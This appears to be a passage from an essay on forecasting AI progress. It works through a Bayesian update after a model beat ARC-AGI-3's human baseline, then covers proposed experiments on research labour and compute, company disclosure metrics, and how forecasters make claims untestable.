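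In April 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* forecast that in a few years AI would be 95 percent reliable at many things that then worked 1 to 5 percent of the time, but would not cause "seismic shifts" in any field. The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months. Whether AI has caused a seismic shift depends on what counts as one, and the forecast gives no measure.

The main error of sceptics has been to underestimate how well machines would score on particular tests a few years later, while optimists have mostly underestimated how long it takes to get from such successes to machines that can do all human work. This is a reason to distrust predictions that a given benchmark will stay unsolved, as well as dates for human-level AI based on benchmark results.

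Some current forecasts are precise enough to score. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and a group of superforecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

### Updating on a failed prediction

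Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games the AI solved. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels.

Bayes' theorem shows how far such a result should change someone's mind. ARC Prize gave no date, so suppose that a critic had added one in March 2026: AI has hit a lasting barrier in learning efficiency, and no model will beat the human baseline on most levels by the end of September. Let H be the claim that the barrier exists and E the event that a model beats the baseline in time. Then

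P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose that the critic starts out 60 percent confident in the barrier. If it exists, E might still happen because a developer had trained a model on many similar games, and the critic puts the chance of that at 5 percent. If there is no barrier, six months is still a short time, so the critic gives E a 30 percent chance. After Astra's result, the critic's confidence should be

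0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.20.

The answer depends on how likely the critic thought it was that special training could produce the result. If the critic had put that chance at 15 percent instead of 5, their confidence would fall only to 43 percent. The critic has to choose this number before seeing the result, because choosing it afterward would let them explain the result away.

If no model had beaten the baseline by September, the critic's confidence would have risen only from 60 to 67 percent, because such a failure was likely whether or not the critic was right. Sceptics therefore deserve little credit for correctly predicting that something won't happen within six months. Astra's result on FrontierMath also shouldn't count as fully independent evidence, since the same advances in training may explain both successes.

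### Experiments on labour and compute

Benchmarks can't show whether research is short of ideas, researchers or chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing data can't either. They use OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 to estimate that the return to research is just under 1, but this assumes that labour and compute grow together. If AI multiplied the labour while compute stayed the same, and compute had a weight of two thirds, the effective return would be a third as large, or about 0.3.

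The estimated return could also be too low because their data leave out university research. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, whose staff and compute probably grow more slowly than its own. Counting that work would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimated return.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, which would show how well one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A company could reduce the cost by replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents.

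The easiest suggested test is to ask research managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers can show whether compute limits progress. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1, multiplying the factors for the two separate increases gives the factor for doubling both. A smaller product means that a shortage of each input limits the benefit of adding the other, and a larger one means that the two inputs substitute easily for each other.

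Doubling is probably too small a change for this purpose. With equal weights and no duplicated effort, the results would be:

| Elasticity of substitution | Product of separate gains, doubling | Product of separate gains, tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 19 |
| *Gain from increasing both* | *2* | *10* |

Few managers could tell a gain of 1.78 from one of 2.12. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the cases much better, though managers have less experience to base an answer on.

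Experiments are limited too, because testing an improvement at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's training run, as Ho and Whitfill point out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay would rather study the abilities that AI researchers need, such as learning from few examples, and track whether AI is acquiring them. That would help forecast when AI could do the research, but it wouldn't show how much faster research would then go.

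### What companies could disclose

Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for figures they already have or could easily collect. These include the training compute of recent models, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the return to research and check whether AI has passed the threshold at which each ECI point adds 15 percent to research effort.

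Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, ranging from benchmark scores to software logs of how researchers spend their time. They recommend using several together because each one can mislead. For example, someone who tracked only the compute needed to reach a 50 percent score might see it fall every year and not notice that the best score anyone can achieve has stayed at 75 percent.

Continued hiring of researchers can make AI seem further from automating research than it is. Chan and colleagues point out that people become more valuable while AI can do most of a job but not all of it, so companies may keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

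Companies and researchers have tried only some of these proposals:

| Proposal | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Randomise compute, or labour and compute | No published trial |
| Ask managers the three questions | No published survey |
| Separate the effects of data and algorithms | Patel and Han, on small models |
| Test whether gains depend on scale | Gundlach and colleagues, on small models |
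| Disclose compute and staffing | METR saw some of Anthropic's figures in confidence |
| Report how staff use AI and how often it succeeds | OpenAI and Anthropic, in part |

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI has reported the productivity of its contributors, the speed of its experiments and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. It has not said what values of these metrics would lead it to limit automation. Nobody appears to have run the experiments on labour and compute, which would do most to settle the dispute about acceleration.

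### How claims become untestable

Critics can protect a claim of intractability by changing the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Landgrebe and Smith's reply about ChatGPT, that its output merely resembles that of a human mind, can be used this way, because a critic who can always give that reply never has to accept that any machine is intelligent.

ARC Prize has made its test harder without changing its definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It looks for tasks that people find easy and AI does not. If a serious search no longer found any such tasks, ARC Prize would have little reason to deny that AI had met its definition.

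Optimists can protect a forecast by finding a new excuse for each delay, and some of these excuses are good. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a forecast that assumed those data centres would exist deserves some allowance. But someone who blames chips one year, regulation the next and public opinion after that, without ever lowering their confidence, is no longer making a testable forecast.

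Both sides can make their claims testable by naming a measure, a date and the inputs they assume. A critic could predict that if training compute at least triples in 2027, the best ECI score will rise by fewer than 5 points. An optimist could predict that it will rise by more than 30 points even if companies add no staff or chips.
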